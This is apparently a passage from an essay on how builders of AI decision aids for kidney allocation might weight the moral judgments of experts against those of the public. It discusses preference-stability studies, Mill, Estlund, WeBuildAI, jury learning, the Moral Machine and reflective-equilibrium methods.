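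But the puzzle is a weaker argument against giving a whole group extra weight, because a builder who sets only two weights, one for professionals and one for lay people, can average out individual luck. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls majority voting a strong baseline but also repeats a warning that it can drown out valid minority voices.

### Asking the same question ten times

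The builders can't check whether people are right, but they might check whether people give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

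They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of times she made her more frequent choice, so it cannot fall below 50 percent. In the second study, average stability was at least 99 percent on the three easy repeated pairs and between 86 and 88 percent on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had been waiting for three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 52.9 percent of the time.

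Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the pair just described. Their choices were also less stable when their other answers suggested they found the two patients almost equally deserving. The researchers note that such a person may be indifferent, which can be a consistent view.

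The team also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time on average, while models of two different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models fitted to answers generated from a fixed rule agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. But the results suggest that a model fitted to one session may represent a person less faithfully than its builders think.

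Someone's reliability on a pair of patients can't exceed her stability, but it can be much lower. If she chooses patient A in 86 percent of sessions, she is right in 86 percent of them if A should get the kidney, and in 14 percent if the other patient should.

Boerstler and colleagues did not test doctors, and they note that doctors or kidney patients might give different results. Even if surgeons were more stable, the difference might not justify much extra weight. Suppose surgeons were 95 percent stable and lay people 86 percent, and a builder generously treated these figures as reliabilities. If errors were independent, a surgeon's judgment would deserve about 1.6 times the weight of a lay person's, far less than the 6.3 times that A needs.

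Repeated questions are more useful for finding people's usual answers than for setting weights. If builders ask someone with a stability of 86 percent the same question in three sessions and take the majority answer, they will record that person's usual choice about 95 percent of the time, provided the answers vary independently. Repetition matters most for the smaller group. If everyone had a stability of 86 percent, wavering would typically shift the result on a given day by about one percentage point among 950 lay people, but by about five points among 50 professionals. A hospital that gives its professionals a large group weight should therefore ask them the hard questions more than once.

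## Reasons for weight that do not depend on who is right

Weighting by reliability gives more say to people who are right more often, or who make different mistakes from everyone else. But a hospital might also owe people a say because its policy affects them, because they pay for the hospital, or because they have to live under its rules. These reasons would hold even if those people's judgments were no more reliable than a surgeon's.

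Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the public's views matter even when experts judge better. They write that the public's concerns may be "different but still valid", and that paying for public hospitals gives the public some right to have its values represented. They also warn that hospitals may lose support if they ignore those values.

The remark that lay people have valid concerns is partly a claim about reliability, since it suggests that they see things experts miss. Paying for a hospital through taxes is a separate reason to give people a say, because a taxpayer can have a claim on how the hospital runs even if her moral judgment is poor. But if payment were the only reason, people who paid more tax would deserve more weight, and a patient too ill to work might deserve none.

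Keeping public support is a practical reason to give weight to lay judgments. Transplants depend on people agreeing to donate organs, so a hospital that lost the public's trust might have fewer kidneys to allocate. However, this reasoning gives the most influence to whoever could do the most damage by withdrawing support. A hospital might listen to a wealthy benefactor on these grounds and ignore dialysis patients, who have nowhere else to go.

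A better reason to give people's judgments weight is that the policy affects them. A dialysis patient could lose years of life if an allocation rule goes against her, and a healthy taxpayer may need a kidney one day. Both have a claim to be heard even if they are not good judges of allocation rules.

### Mill's extra votes for the educated

People who have a claim to be heard may not have a claim to an equal say. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that everyone with a direct interest in a matter should have a voice, but he called an equal voice for everyone "a totally different proposition". He thought that when two people with a shared interest in a matter disagree about it, the opinion of the wiser or better person is worth more. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser or better, but thought we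 can tell roughly when comparing large groups.

Mill therefore proposed *plural voting*. Foremen, bankers, members of the professions and university graduates would get two or more votes, and anyone else could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. He refused to give extra votes for property, which he considered a very poor sign of ability. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant the scheme to be permanent, although many interpreters have read it as a temporary step towards equal votes.

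Mill also held that the educated must never have so many votes that they outweigh the rest of the community. In the earlier survey, the 50 professionals would outweigh the 950 lay people only if each professional had more than 19 votes. The aid switches its recommendation to patient A when each has about 6.3 votes. Mill's limit would therefore let the professionals overrule the lay majority, but only because 40 percent of lay people agree with them.

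Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, suggests that Mill saw two purposes in voting. People vote to tell the government what their interests are, which takes no special competence, and to express a judgment about the common good, which does. On this reading, the first purpose requires that everyone have a vote, even people who judge badly, and the second justifies giving some people more say than others.

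A builder could copy this by dividing half of an aid's weight equally among all respondents and the other half according to competence. The 50 professionals would get 5 percent of the equal half. For A to win, they would need 45 percent of the other half, which means counting each professional as much as about 15 lay people there. Giving everyone a basic share makes it much harder for experts to overrule the majority.

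A survey answer doesn't show whether the respondent is reporting what she needs or what she thinks is fair. A patient on a waiting list who says that waiting time should count for more may be doing either or both.

### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from knowledge to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*.

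David Estlund argues that a justification for making people obey must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so a government could not use it to justify coercing them. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to education. Educated people may share some trait that distorts their moral views. Researchers can control for familiar traits such as class and religion, but a reasonable citizen might suspect that others remain.

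A religious patient could doubt that mostly secular ethicists are the best judges of who should get a kidney. On Estlund's view, her doubt could count against their authority even if no one showed that she was right. Archard worries that deferring to philosophers may conflict with democracy. Estlund goes further by saying that experts could have authority only if all qualified points of view can accept their expertise.

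Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund, however, thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance, in a way that can be recognised from all qualified points of view. If only fairness between voters mattered, he points out, a government could toss a coin and save the expense of elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong.

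Estlund's objection may also allow Mill's plural voting. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his view, argues that requiring general acceptability does not rule it out. A citizen who would never accept government by ethicists might accept giving each ethicist two votes.

### Advice and authority

Estlund writes about laws that a government can enforce, whereas a moral decision aid only advises a surgeon, who is free to ignore it. He also notes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise. A surgeon who consults an aid that gives ethicists most of the weight does not put herself under anyone's authority, just as she would not by asking an ethicist for advice.

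But the patient who doesn't get the kidney hasn't consented to anything, and the advice may influence who that patient is. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's kidney choices respond to statements that supposedly come from an AI. Some participants read that an AI had found they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about the patients' dependents, but the researchers had assigned the statements at random. In a study of 322 people, those who read this statement chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent among those who read no assessment.

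The evidence is weak. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, the opposite statement had no clear effect, and an earlier study of 91 people found no effect. The statements also described participants' values rather than recommending a patient. Still, the statements were made up, and a hospital would presumably present its aid's recommendations as worth following.

How far Estlund's objection applies therefore depends on how people use the aid's output. It hardly applies when one surgeon consults the aid in an unusual case. It applies fully if the people who write allocation rules turn the aid's weights into a points table, because thousands of patients are then subject to the result. In that case, public involvement has value apart from improving the judgments. Simana (2023), in *Malleable Morality*, argues that public involvement lends legitimacy to health policies that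 might otherwise rest entirely on the moral views of unelected experts and officials.

### Responsibility for the decision

Surgeons can also claim weight for their moral judgments because they are accountable for the decision, even if their judgment is no better than a layperson's. The surgeon who transplants a kidney has to answer for her choice to the hospital, to the patient she passed over and perhaps to a court. It would be unfair to hold her responsible while expecting her to follow the opinions of people who will never have to explain it to anyone.

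This responsibility, however, belongs to the surgeon on the case. Neither the 50 professionals nor the 950 lay people in the survey will answer for her decision, so her responsibility is no reason for builders to give the professionals' judgments extra weight. It does justify leaving the final decision to her, which an advisory aid already does. If builders also gave surgeons as a group more votes because of their responsibility, they would be counting it twice.

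Responsibility can also distort judgment. If a hospital assesses its surgeons by how long their transplanted kidneys last, the surgeons have a reason to favour healthier patients that has nothing to do with who ought to get the kidney. Members of the public don't have this incentive.

### Majorities and unpopular patients

A majority can be entitled to a say and still use it unjustly. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that people are often unwilling to give organs to patients because of features that did not contribute to the organ failure and don't affect the prognosis. A former prisoner who needs an organ has as much at stake as any other patient, but few voters are in his situation.

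The way builders combine people's models can make this worse. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a method that represents each person's priorities as a list of numbers, one for each feature, and averages the lists. They assumed a majority and a minority, each with uniform priorities. On their assumptions, the minority can get its way in a smaller share of disputed cases when the groups disagree more often. A minority of 20 percent gets its way in about 18 percent of disputed cases if the groups disagree on a third of all cases, but in only about 6 percent if they disagree on five sixths.

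A separate vote on each case would be even harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also discuss letting one randomly chosen person's priorities decide. This would give the minority's priorities a 20 percent chance of being used, but a patient's chance of a kidney would then depend on who was chosen.

Experts can be unjust to minorities too, so it doesn't follow that they should have extra weight. Simana describes how several American states, on expert advice, adopted rules for rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic that excluded some people with mental disabilities. Experts on a German commission on self-driving cars were more protective of a vulnerable group. They rejected all discrimination by age, while most of the public would spare children at the expense of the elderly, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource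 AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. A hospital that wants to protect unpopular patients would do better to rule out certain grounds for refusing them than to rely on either group's votes.

### Which public

If people get weight because a decision affects them, patients should perhaps get more than others. Turner notes that the idea of a right to a say in what concerns you leads naturally to giving a greater say to those with more at stake. In a survey of 50 kidney patients and 950 other people, counting each patient ten times would give the patients about a third of the total weight.

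But patients compete for the same kidneys. If 10 of the 50 used to drink heavily, the other 40, who also have extra votes, stand to gain from a rule that moves former drinkers down the list. The 10 would have only about 7 percent of the weight. Weighting people by their stakes helps patients against the healthy public but does little for an unpopular minority of patients.

Another possibility is to ask the local community. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of North Carolina counting a murderer's criminal record against him when allocating kidneys, while California ignores it. He would let each state follow its own view, partly because the hospitals are state-funded. "Different states have different values and make somewhat different laws," he told the Templeton World Charity Foundation. But he said it would be "horrendous" if a state refused kidneys to African Americans. So local approval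 can settle a question only within a range of reasonable answers, and somebody has to decide where that range ends.

A single aid for both states could override the majority in the smaller one. Suppose 60 percent of North Carolinians and 40 percent of Californians would count the criminal record. California has about three and a half times as many people, so overall support would be about 44 percent, and a joint aid would ignore the record in both states. Separate aids would follow the majority in each state.

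However, a kidney can cross a state border, and a patient refused one in his own state might reasonably ask why he would have received it in another. American allocation already follows national rules. Robinson and Rosenblat's talk *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* describes how the country replaced its kidney allocation algorithm in December 2014 after more than ten years of planning and unusually open public debate. Because such rules govern patients nationwide, people across the country have a claim to help shape them. The two-state approach fits better where a hospital's own community supplies both the money and the organs.

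Giving weight to the judgments of people outside the country would be harder to justify. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, people in countries with a strong rule of law were more willing to spare pedestrians who obeyed the traffic lights over those who didn't. A hospital that trained its aid on answers from around the world would partly be applying the values of people who neither pay for it nor use it.

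### How a food charity divided the votes

In the *WeBuildAI* project, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved choose the weights themselves. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose which organisation received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20 percent of the organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives, and no technical fact determines how much extra driving is worthwhile.

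Staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations each built a model of their priorities. They chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in poverty, travel time and other features, and some also wrote scoring rules. Each model ranks all the recipients for every donation. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives an organisation more points the higher it stands in each ranking. A staff member sees the organisations with the most points and makes the final choice.

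The researchers asked participants how much each group should count. All but one thought the weight should depend on a group's role. *WeBuildAI* reports the average answers, which the researchers divided equally among the models in each group:

| Group | Group weight | Models | Weight per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2% |
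| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8% |

Each staff member counted about five times as much as someone from a recipient organisation. With equal weight per person, the staff would have had 13 percent of the total.

Participants gave staff the most weight because staff run the service and know most about the whole system. They valued volunteers' experience of dealing with both donors and recipients, and thought recipient organisations' opinions mattered because they have to accept the food. They gave donors the least weight because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building, and the donors agreed. These reasons mix knowledge with involvement, so we can't tell from the weights how much participants would have given for either one alone.

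The project does show how unequal weights might meet Estlund's objection. Of the 15 people whose answers the researchers report, 13 gave the staff the most weight. Only three staff members took part, so at least ten of those 13 were outsiders who chose to give the staff more say than themselves. A hospital could likewise ask lay people how much extra weight, if any, surgeons should have. If most lay people wanted surgeons to count five times as much as themselves, a builder who insisted on equal votes on the public's behalf would be overruling the public.

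But the people who eat the food had no part in the decision. The researchers left them out because these clients knew little about how the service worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lack of knowledge is a reason to doubt someone's judgment about delivery routes, but it doesn't weaken a claim based on needing the food. The researchers planned to include these clients later, with some teaching about the service.

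When the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, the half of the organisations that received least got about 20 percent of the donations, up from about 5 percent under the staff's choices. The median journey was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The researchers did not compare these weights with equal ones, so the improvement may come more from using an algorithm than from how they divided the votes.

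Many participants thought better of the charity after taking part. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it. A lay person who is outvoted on how past drinking should count might likewise consider a kidney allocation aid fair, if she had a real say in it.

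### Equal weight without equal information

Suppose a region's public hospitals must agree on how much weight to give a patient's age relative to time on the kidney waiting list. All the residents help to pay for the hospitals, any of them could develop kidney disease, and the rule will apply to them all. Their claims as payers and possible patients are roughly equal, even though some have read a great deal about transplants and others nothing. This supports giving each resident, surgeons included, one vote.

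If people's judgments get weight because each person has a claim to a say, there is also no reason to discount them for shared mistakes. When lay people's errors are correlated, 950 of them may provide only as much evidence as ten independent judges, but all 950 still have that claim, just as a town's residents each keep their vote even if they all read the same newspaper.

This reasoning applies only to the choice between values. People's equal claim to say how much age should matter does not extend to estimating how long a kidney will last in a 70-year-old, and the hospitals should get that estimate from people who can make it. The reasoning also fails for judgments that are no better than chance, because Estlund's coin would do just as well.

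Correcting people's judgments also takes more care if they have a right to a say. If the aid uses a lay person's answer only as evidence, builders can replace it with a prediction of her informed answer whenever the prediction is more reliable. But if the aid uses her answer because she has a right to a say, replacing it might give her vote to a statistical model. Builders should therefore show her the missing facts and ask again where they can. If she understands the facts and still gives the same answer, it should count in full, even if the model predicted that she would change her mind.

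## Designs that keep expert and lay judgments apart

A hospital may accept that some experts judge better and that the public has a claim to a say, but still have no good way to decide how much weight to give each group. It could choose a decision aid that doesn't need those weights. The aid could show the groups' judgments side by side. Or experts could rule out some grounds for a decision and the public could weigh the rest. Or a panel could compare public attitudes with moral theories and revise what doesn't fit. Someone still has to decide what to do when the groups disagree, and the designs differ mainly in who that is.

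### Separate reports

In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviews, Jana Schaich Borg, the neuroscientist on the kidney team, proposed an aid that would show a user, such as a surgeon, whether her choice fits her own past choices, and whether it fits those of her local group, her profession and the whole population. If the surgeon is consistent but hardly anyone agrees with her, Schaich Borg thinks she should ask whether she has a motive that she ought to reconsider.

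The builders need a model of the surgeon and survey answers from each group, but they don't have to combine the groups' answers. In the example with 50 transplant professionals and 950 lay people, the surgeon would read that 80 percent of the professionals would give the kidney to patient A and 60 percent of the public would give it to patient B. The aid could add that patient A has the majority of the weighted support if the surgeon gives the professionals more than 25 percent of the total weight. The surgeon then only has to decide whether they should get more than that, even if she can't choose between 40 and 60 percent.

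Reporting each group's judgment separately leaves the surgeon to decide how much weight each one gets. This has some merit, because she knows the patients and has to answer for the decision. But she belongs to one of the groups she is weighing, and at 3 a.m. she may pick the report that agrees with her. With several reports, she will usually find one. If three groups each had a 70 percent chance of agreeing with her, independently of one another, at least one would agree in about 97 percent of cases.

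The builders also keep some influence. They decide whether "local group" means the hospital's staff or the people of the county, and whether dialysis patients' judgments are reported separately or counted with the public's. Schaich Borg would also tailor the presentation to each user, because people can find it very hard to be told that a judgment they feel strongly about conflicts with their own values. Some might take this better from a machine than from a colleague, while others might find it harsher. Tailoring could help surgeons listen, but if the aid shows the public's view first to one surgeon and last to another, the two may well give it different weight.

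### Ten cases in an hour

Sinnott-Armstrong's imaginary hospital committee uses a simpler aid that has learned only from the committee's own past judgments. The committee has an hour for ten cases and disagrees with the aid on two, so it can give those two 30 minutes each instead of six. Nobody has to decide how to weight expert judgments against lay ones, because the aid contains no lay judgments apart from those of any lay members.

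The method works well only if the committee is usually right when the aid agrees with it. Suppose the committee and the aid each get two of the ten cases wrong, and one of those cases is the same for both. They then disagree about two cases, and nobody discusses the one they both got wrong. Shared mistakes are likely, because the aid learned from the committee. If the members usually decide the aid is wrong and correct it, it will come to agree with them more often even if their judgment doesn't improve.

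The aid may also disagree with the committee only because its prediction is wrong. In Boerstler and colleagues' work, even two models of the same person disagreed on about a fifth of pairs of patients. Sinnott-Armstrong said in the interview that an early demonstration at a computer science conference had predicted people's choices better than chance, but not as well as the team had hoped. Keswani and colleagues warn that people may stop trusting an AI whose model does not capture how they make moral decisions. A committee that kept spending its hour on prediction errors would have good reason to stop using the aid.

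A report on public opinion could catch some of the mistakes the committee has made for years, but extra reports take time. If four reports each disagreed with the committee on two cases in ten, independently of one another, about six of the ten would have at least one disagreement, and each would get ten minutes. The committee could limit its discussion to cases where at least 70 percent of some group disagrees with it. That threshold would work much like a weight, because it determines how much public disagreement it takes for the committee to reconsider.

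### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person who uses a system decide whose judgments count. Their software identifies toxic online comments, a task on which people disagree a lot. It learns to predict how each person who rated its training data would rate a new comment. A moderator chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women. The software then draws many juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating, and reports a typical result along with how the jurors voted.

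A hospital could reserve four of 12 jury seats for transplant professionals and eight for lay people. With the same figures as before, an average of 53 percent of jurors would choose patient A. About 47 percent of such juries would favour A, 29 percent would favour B, and the rest would split evenly. The hospital should therefore draw many juries rather than rely on one, and show how much they vary. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision, which here is replacing two of the four professionals with lay people.

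Eighteen moderators of online communities tested the method. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries that matched the mix of people in a large existing dataset would have had. This changed the software's classification of 14 percent of comments. If kidney cases were similar, the choice of jury would matter only in a minority of them, and a hospital could limit its debate about weights to those cases.

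Jury seats are weights that lay people can easily understand and argue about. Giving professionals four of the 12 seats gives them a third of the weight. But whoever chooses the jury has a lot of power, and Gordon and colleagues recommend the method "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". An administrator who wanted patient A to get the kidney could keep changing the jury until A won. The hospital could prevent this by publishing the number of seats for each group before anyone sees the patients. This would fix the group weights in advance, as the builders of a single-verdict aid do, though more openly.

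### How users respond to labels

Separate reports need labels, and a label may affect a surgeon as much as the judgment under it. The Duke University experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which participants read invented assessments of their own values, included a study that compared two sources. Some of its 369 participants read that, according to an AI, they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about their dependents. Others read the same statement but learned that it came from a test by "expert psychologists". They then made 20 choices between a patient who would live longer and one with more dependents:

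| Source of the invented statement | Average share of choices for the patient who would live longer |
|---|---|
| No statement | 40% |
| AI | 45% |
| "Expert psychologists" | 60% |

The difference between the AI group and the group with no statement could easily be due to chance. The psychologists' statement had a much larger effect, which was statistically significant, as was the difference between the two sources. The opposite statement, that participants cared more about dependents, had no detectable effect whether it came from the AI or the psychologists.

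The participants were online workers, and people may reasonably believe that psychologists know more than an AI about what others care about. So the study doesn't show that surgeons would defer to ethicists. But it suggests that a surgeon might give a report more weight just because it is labeled "expert", even if nobody intended that. Builders could check by showing surgeons the same percentages with the labels swapped. The label "AI" may have the opposite effect. *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites research suggesting that people remain reluctant to give machines moral authority, even though they often rate AI's moral advice highly.

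The timing of the reports may also matter. In the first Duke study, which found no effect, participants made ten choices before they read the assessment. In the later studies they read it first. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first study may have settled on a rule that made them harder to influence, although the team also changed the choices and the wording between studies. This is weak support for having surgeons write down a provisional answer before they see anyone else's, as Sinnott-Armstrong's committee does. Writing an answer first would make surgeons less likely to follow a bad report, but perhaps also less likely to follow a good one.

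Reasons might help a surgeon more than percentages. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI seemed to give users arguments for competing answers, and the users then reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves. A kidney aid could print each group's best argument under its percentage, so that the surgeon can assess the arguments as well as who is in each group and how many of its members agree.

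### Experts rule out features, the public weighs the rest

Another way to avoid blending expert and lay judgments is to ask the two groups different questions. The German transport minister set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Under the same rule, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

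In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission that wrote the guidelines, considered a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He said the car should not choose between them based on their characteristics, because "Human dignity is inviolable."

Public opinion seemed to be very different. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million choices about unavoidable crashes from people in 233 countries and territories. The probability of sparing young people was 49 percentage points higher than for old people. Awad and colleagues noted that this conflicted with the German rule. They did not think policymakers had to follow the public, but warned that those who gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face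 a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

If experts rule out age and the public sets the trade-offs between the remaining features, builders don't have to average the two groups' answers to the same question. But experts then have all the weight on whether age may count, so whoever divides up the questions decides how much weight each group gets. In Germany, lawmakers have since adopted the commission's answer. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2003), the road traffic act with later amendments, requires that self-driving cars give no weight to personal characteristics when they can't avoid endangering someone's life. The rule now has the authority of an elected parliament, which a commission of experts could not have given it.

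The public may also have agreed with the commission all along. Participants in the Moral Machine had to choose who would die and could not say that a feature should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved women. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 percent did so. In a separate experiment with 993 Americans, 89.9 percent preferred a car that ignored features such as age, gender and status to one that used them.

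Kidney surveys that make people choose between two patients have the same weakness. Someone who always picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients may be using age only because she has to pick somehow. AID reduces the problem by first asking people which features should count.

The public can also rule out features itself. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 lay people in the UK. Most thought that past crime, future crime, future contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender were irrelevant to who should get a liver. But most would give priority to younger patients and to those who had drunk less in the past. Their answers were much the same whether an AI or a transplant committee made the decision. If a British hospital let people like these choose which features to consider, past drinking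 would count, whereas a commission that followed the German example might exclude both drinking and age.

### Features that come back under another name

Banning one feature may achieve little if a closely related one is still allowed. An aid that ignores age but counts the years of life a patient would gain will still usually favour a 25-year-old over a 60-year-old. Sinnott-Armstrong defended counting years in the Templeton interview. In his view, it treats each year of anyone's life as equally valuable, and young people have more years left. Someone who objects to favouring the young might see counting years as a way of using age indirectly, so the experts who ban age also have to decide whether expected years of life may count.

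In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) writes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, many people in Britain thought an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law. Doctors used "frailty" instead, which he considers a stand-in for the chance and length of survival and the quality of life.

Experts can influence the result even when they only supply facts. Suppose the public decides that urgency and the chance of survival should each count for half. On a scale of 0 to 100, patient A scores 90 for urgency and patient B scores 60. A has an 85 percent chance of surviving one year after the transplant and a 50 percent chance of surviving five. For B, the figures are 95 and 90 percent. A ranks higher if the experts report one-year survival, but B ranks higher if they report five-year survival.

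| Survival measure the doctors use | A's total | B's total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 87.5 | 77.5 | A |
| Five years | 70 | 75 | B |

The doctors' choice of survival measure determines which patient the aid recommends, even though the public's weights are the same in both rows and all the doctors' figures could be accurate. The hospital could let the public choose the measure too, after doctors explain what each one means for patients. Or the aid could calculate both totals and alert the surgeon when they lead to different recommendations.

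### Revising public attitudes and theories

Experts and the public could instead work on the same question in turn. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described, a person adjusts her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) adapts the method for public policy, starting with the public's judgments instead of one philosopher's.

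Researchers first survey a representative sample. They check that respondents understood the facts and had time to reflect, and leave out answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions. Small groups of citizens may then discuss the issue. Finally, policymakers and other deliberators, who may include ethicists, doctors, lawyers and lay people, compare the public's attitudes with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The deliberators have strong reason to let an attitude shape policy if it fits several theories, but should dismiss one that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

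Savulescu and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars, using three theories. Utilitarians want the result that does the most good. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. On a Kantian view, everyone has equal dignity, so nobody may trade some people's rights for the good of others. Roughly, the theories treat three of the Moral Machine preferences as follows:

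| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports | Supports | Rejects |
| Save younger people | Supports | Supports if the age difference is large | Rejects |
| Save women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

They conclude that numbers should count but sex should not. They leave age open to further deliberation, and suggest that perhaps only large age differences should count. The German commission started from something like the Kantian view and banned all distinctions by age.

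The people who do the revising now face the weighting problem, which includes deciding which theories to consider and how much weight to give each. Two of the three theories support saving the young, but only two of four would if the deliberators added the philosopher John Harris's "fair innings" view, which gives everyone under about 70 equal priority. Savulescu and colleagues would not simply count theories, and they allow deliberators to give more weight to those that reflect the public's views. But ethicists mostly decide which theories are serious, so they have a lot of influence over the result even if none of them sits on the panel.

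The method is least helpful on the questions where hospitals most need help, such as whether patients responsible for their illness should get lower priority. Savulescu and colleagues expect utilitarians to consider only the consequences of such a policy, while contractualists can also ask what patients deserve. The theories might therefore disagree about whether past drinking should lower a patient's priority, and the paper offers no "ready recipe" for such cases. Savulescu and colleagues do argue that public attitudes should count for more when reasonable people disagree. The lay view about drinkers could then prevail, but only if the deliberators think the disagreement is reasonable.

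In the 2021 version, the deliberators don't revise the theories and only assess how well public attitudes fit them. Savulescu now describes revising either the theories or the attitudes, and admits that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide which. In one of his examples, the public strongly favoured a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old when each would live another 20 years. Utilitarianism gives no reason for this preference, so he suggests that the younger person deserves more because she has had less life. The argument is plausible, but someone who can look for a new argument whenever the theories don't fit can probably justify any public attitude they share.

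Revision can also remove prejudices that a survey average would keep. In surveys by Savulescu and others, people preferred to save patients without disabilities, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu thinks there is a strong case for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration, because after adapting they report being as happy as other people. An aid that learned only from the survey answers would have ranked these patients lower.

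Savulescu would make such revisions easier to challenge by publishing the result as a decision tree, so that someone who disagrees can point to the step they would change. His tree for allocating scarce ventilators starts with the chance of survival and how long each patient would need the machine, then offers optional steps for other values such as equality. He says his team surveyed the public about ventilators but did not try to fully reconcile the answers with the theories, so the tree does not yet test the whole method.

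### What the British public would accept

In the liver survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents found the use of AI in allocation acceptable, and 87.2 percent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. About 73 percent thought AI was less likely than humans to consider the nuances of each case. Only 10.5 percent said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped allocate them, but a fall in donations of that size would lead to more deaths.

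About 41 percent of respondents wanted the AI to learn its values from past human decisions, 35 percent wanted people to program it with specific objectives, and the rest were neutral. Learning from past decisions would give nearly all the weight to the committees that made them without anyone having to say so, while programming objectives would require someone to state the weights. Respondents may not have seen the choice in these terms, and the researchers describe the answers as fairly intuitive.

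When respondents divided 100 points between five qualities of a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality and consistency. Understanding how a decision was reached came fourth, ahead only of empathy. The public might therefore not insist on seeing expert and lay judgments separately. But the surgeon who has to decide may need to see both, and the survey did not include surgeons. A hospital could test this on past cases by showing some of its surgeons a single verdict and others separate reports of expert and lay judgments. It could then record how often the surgeons in each group changed their minds, and in whose favour.
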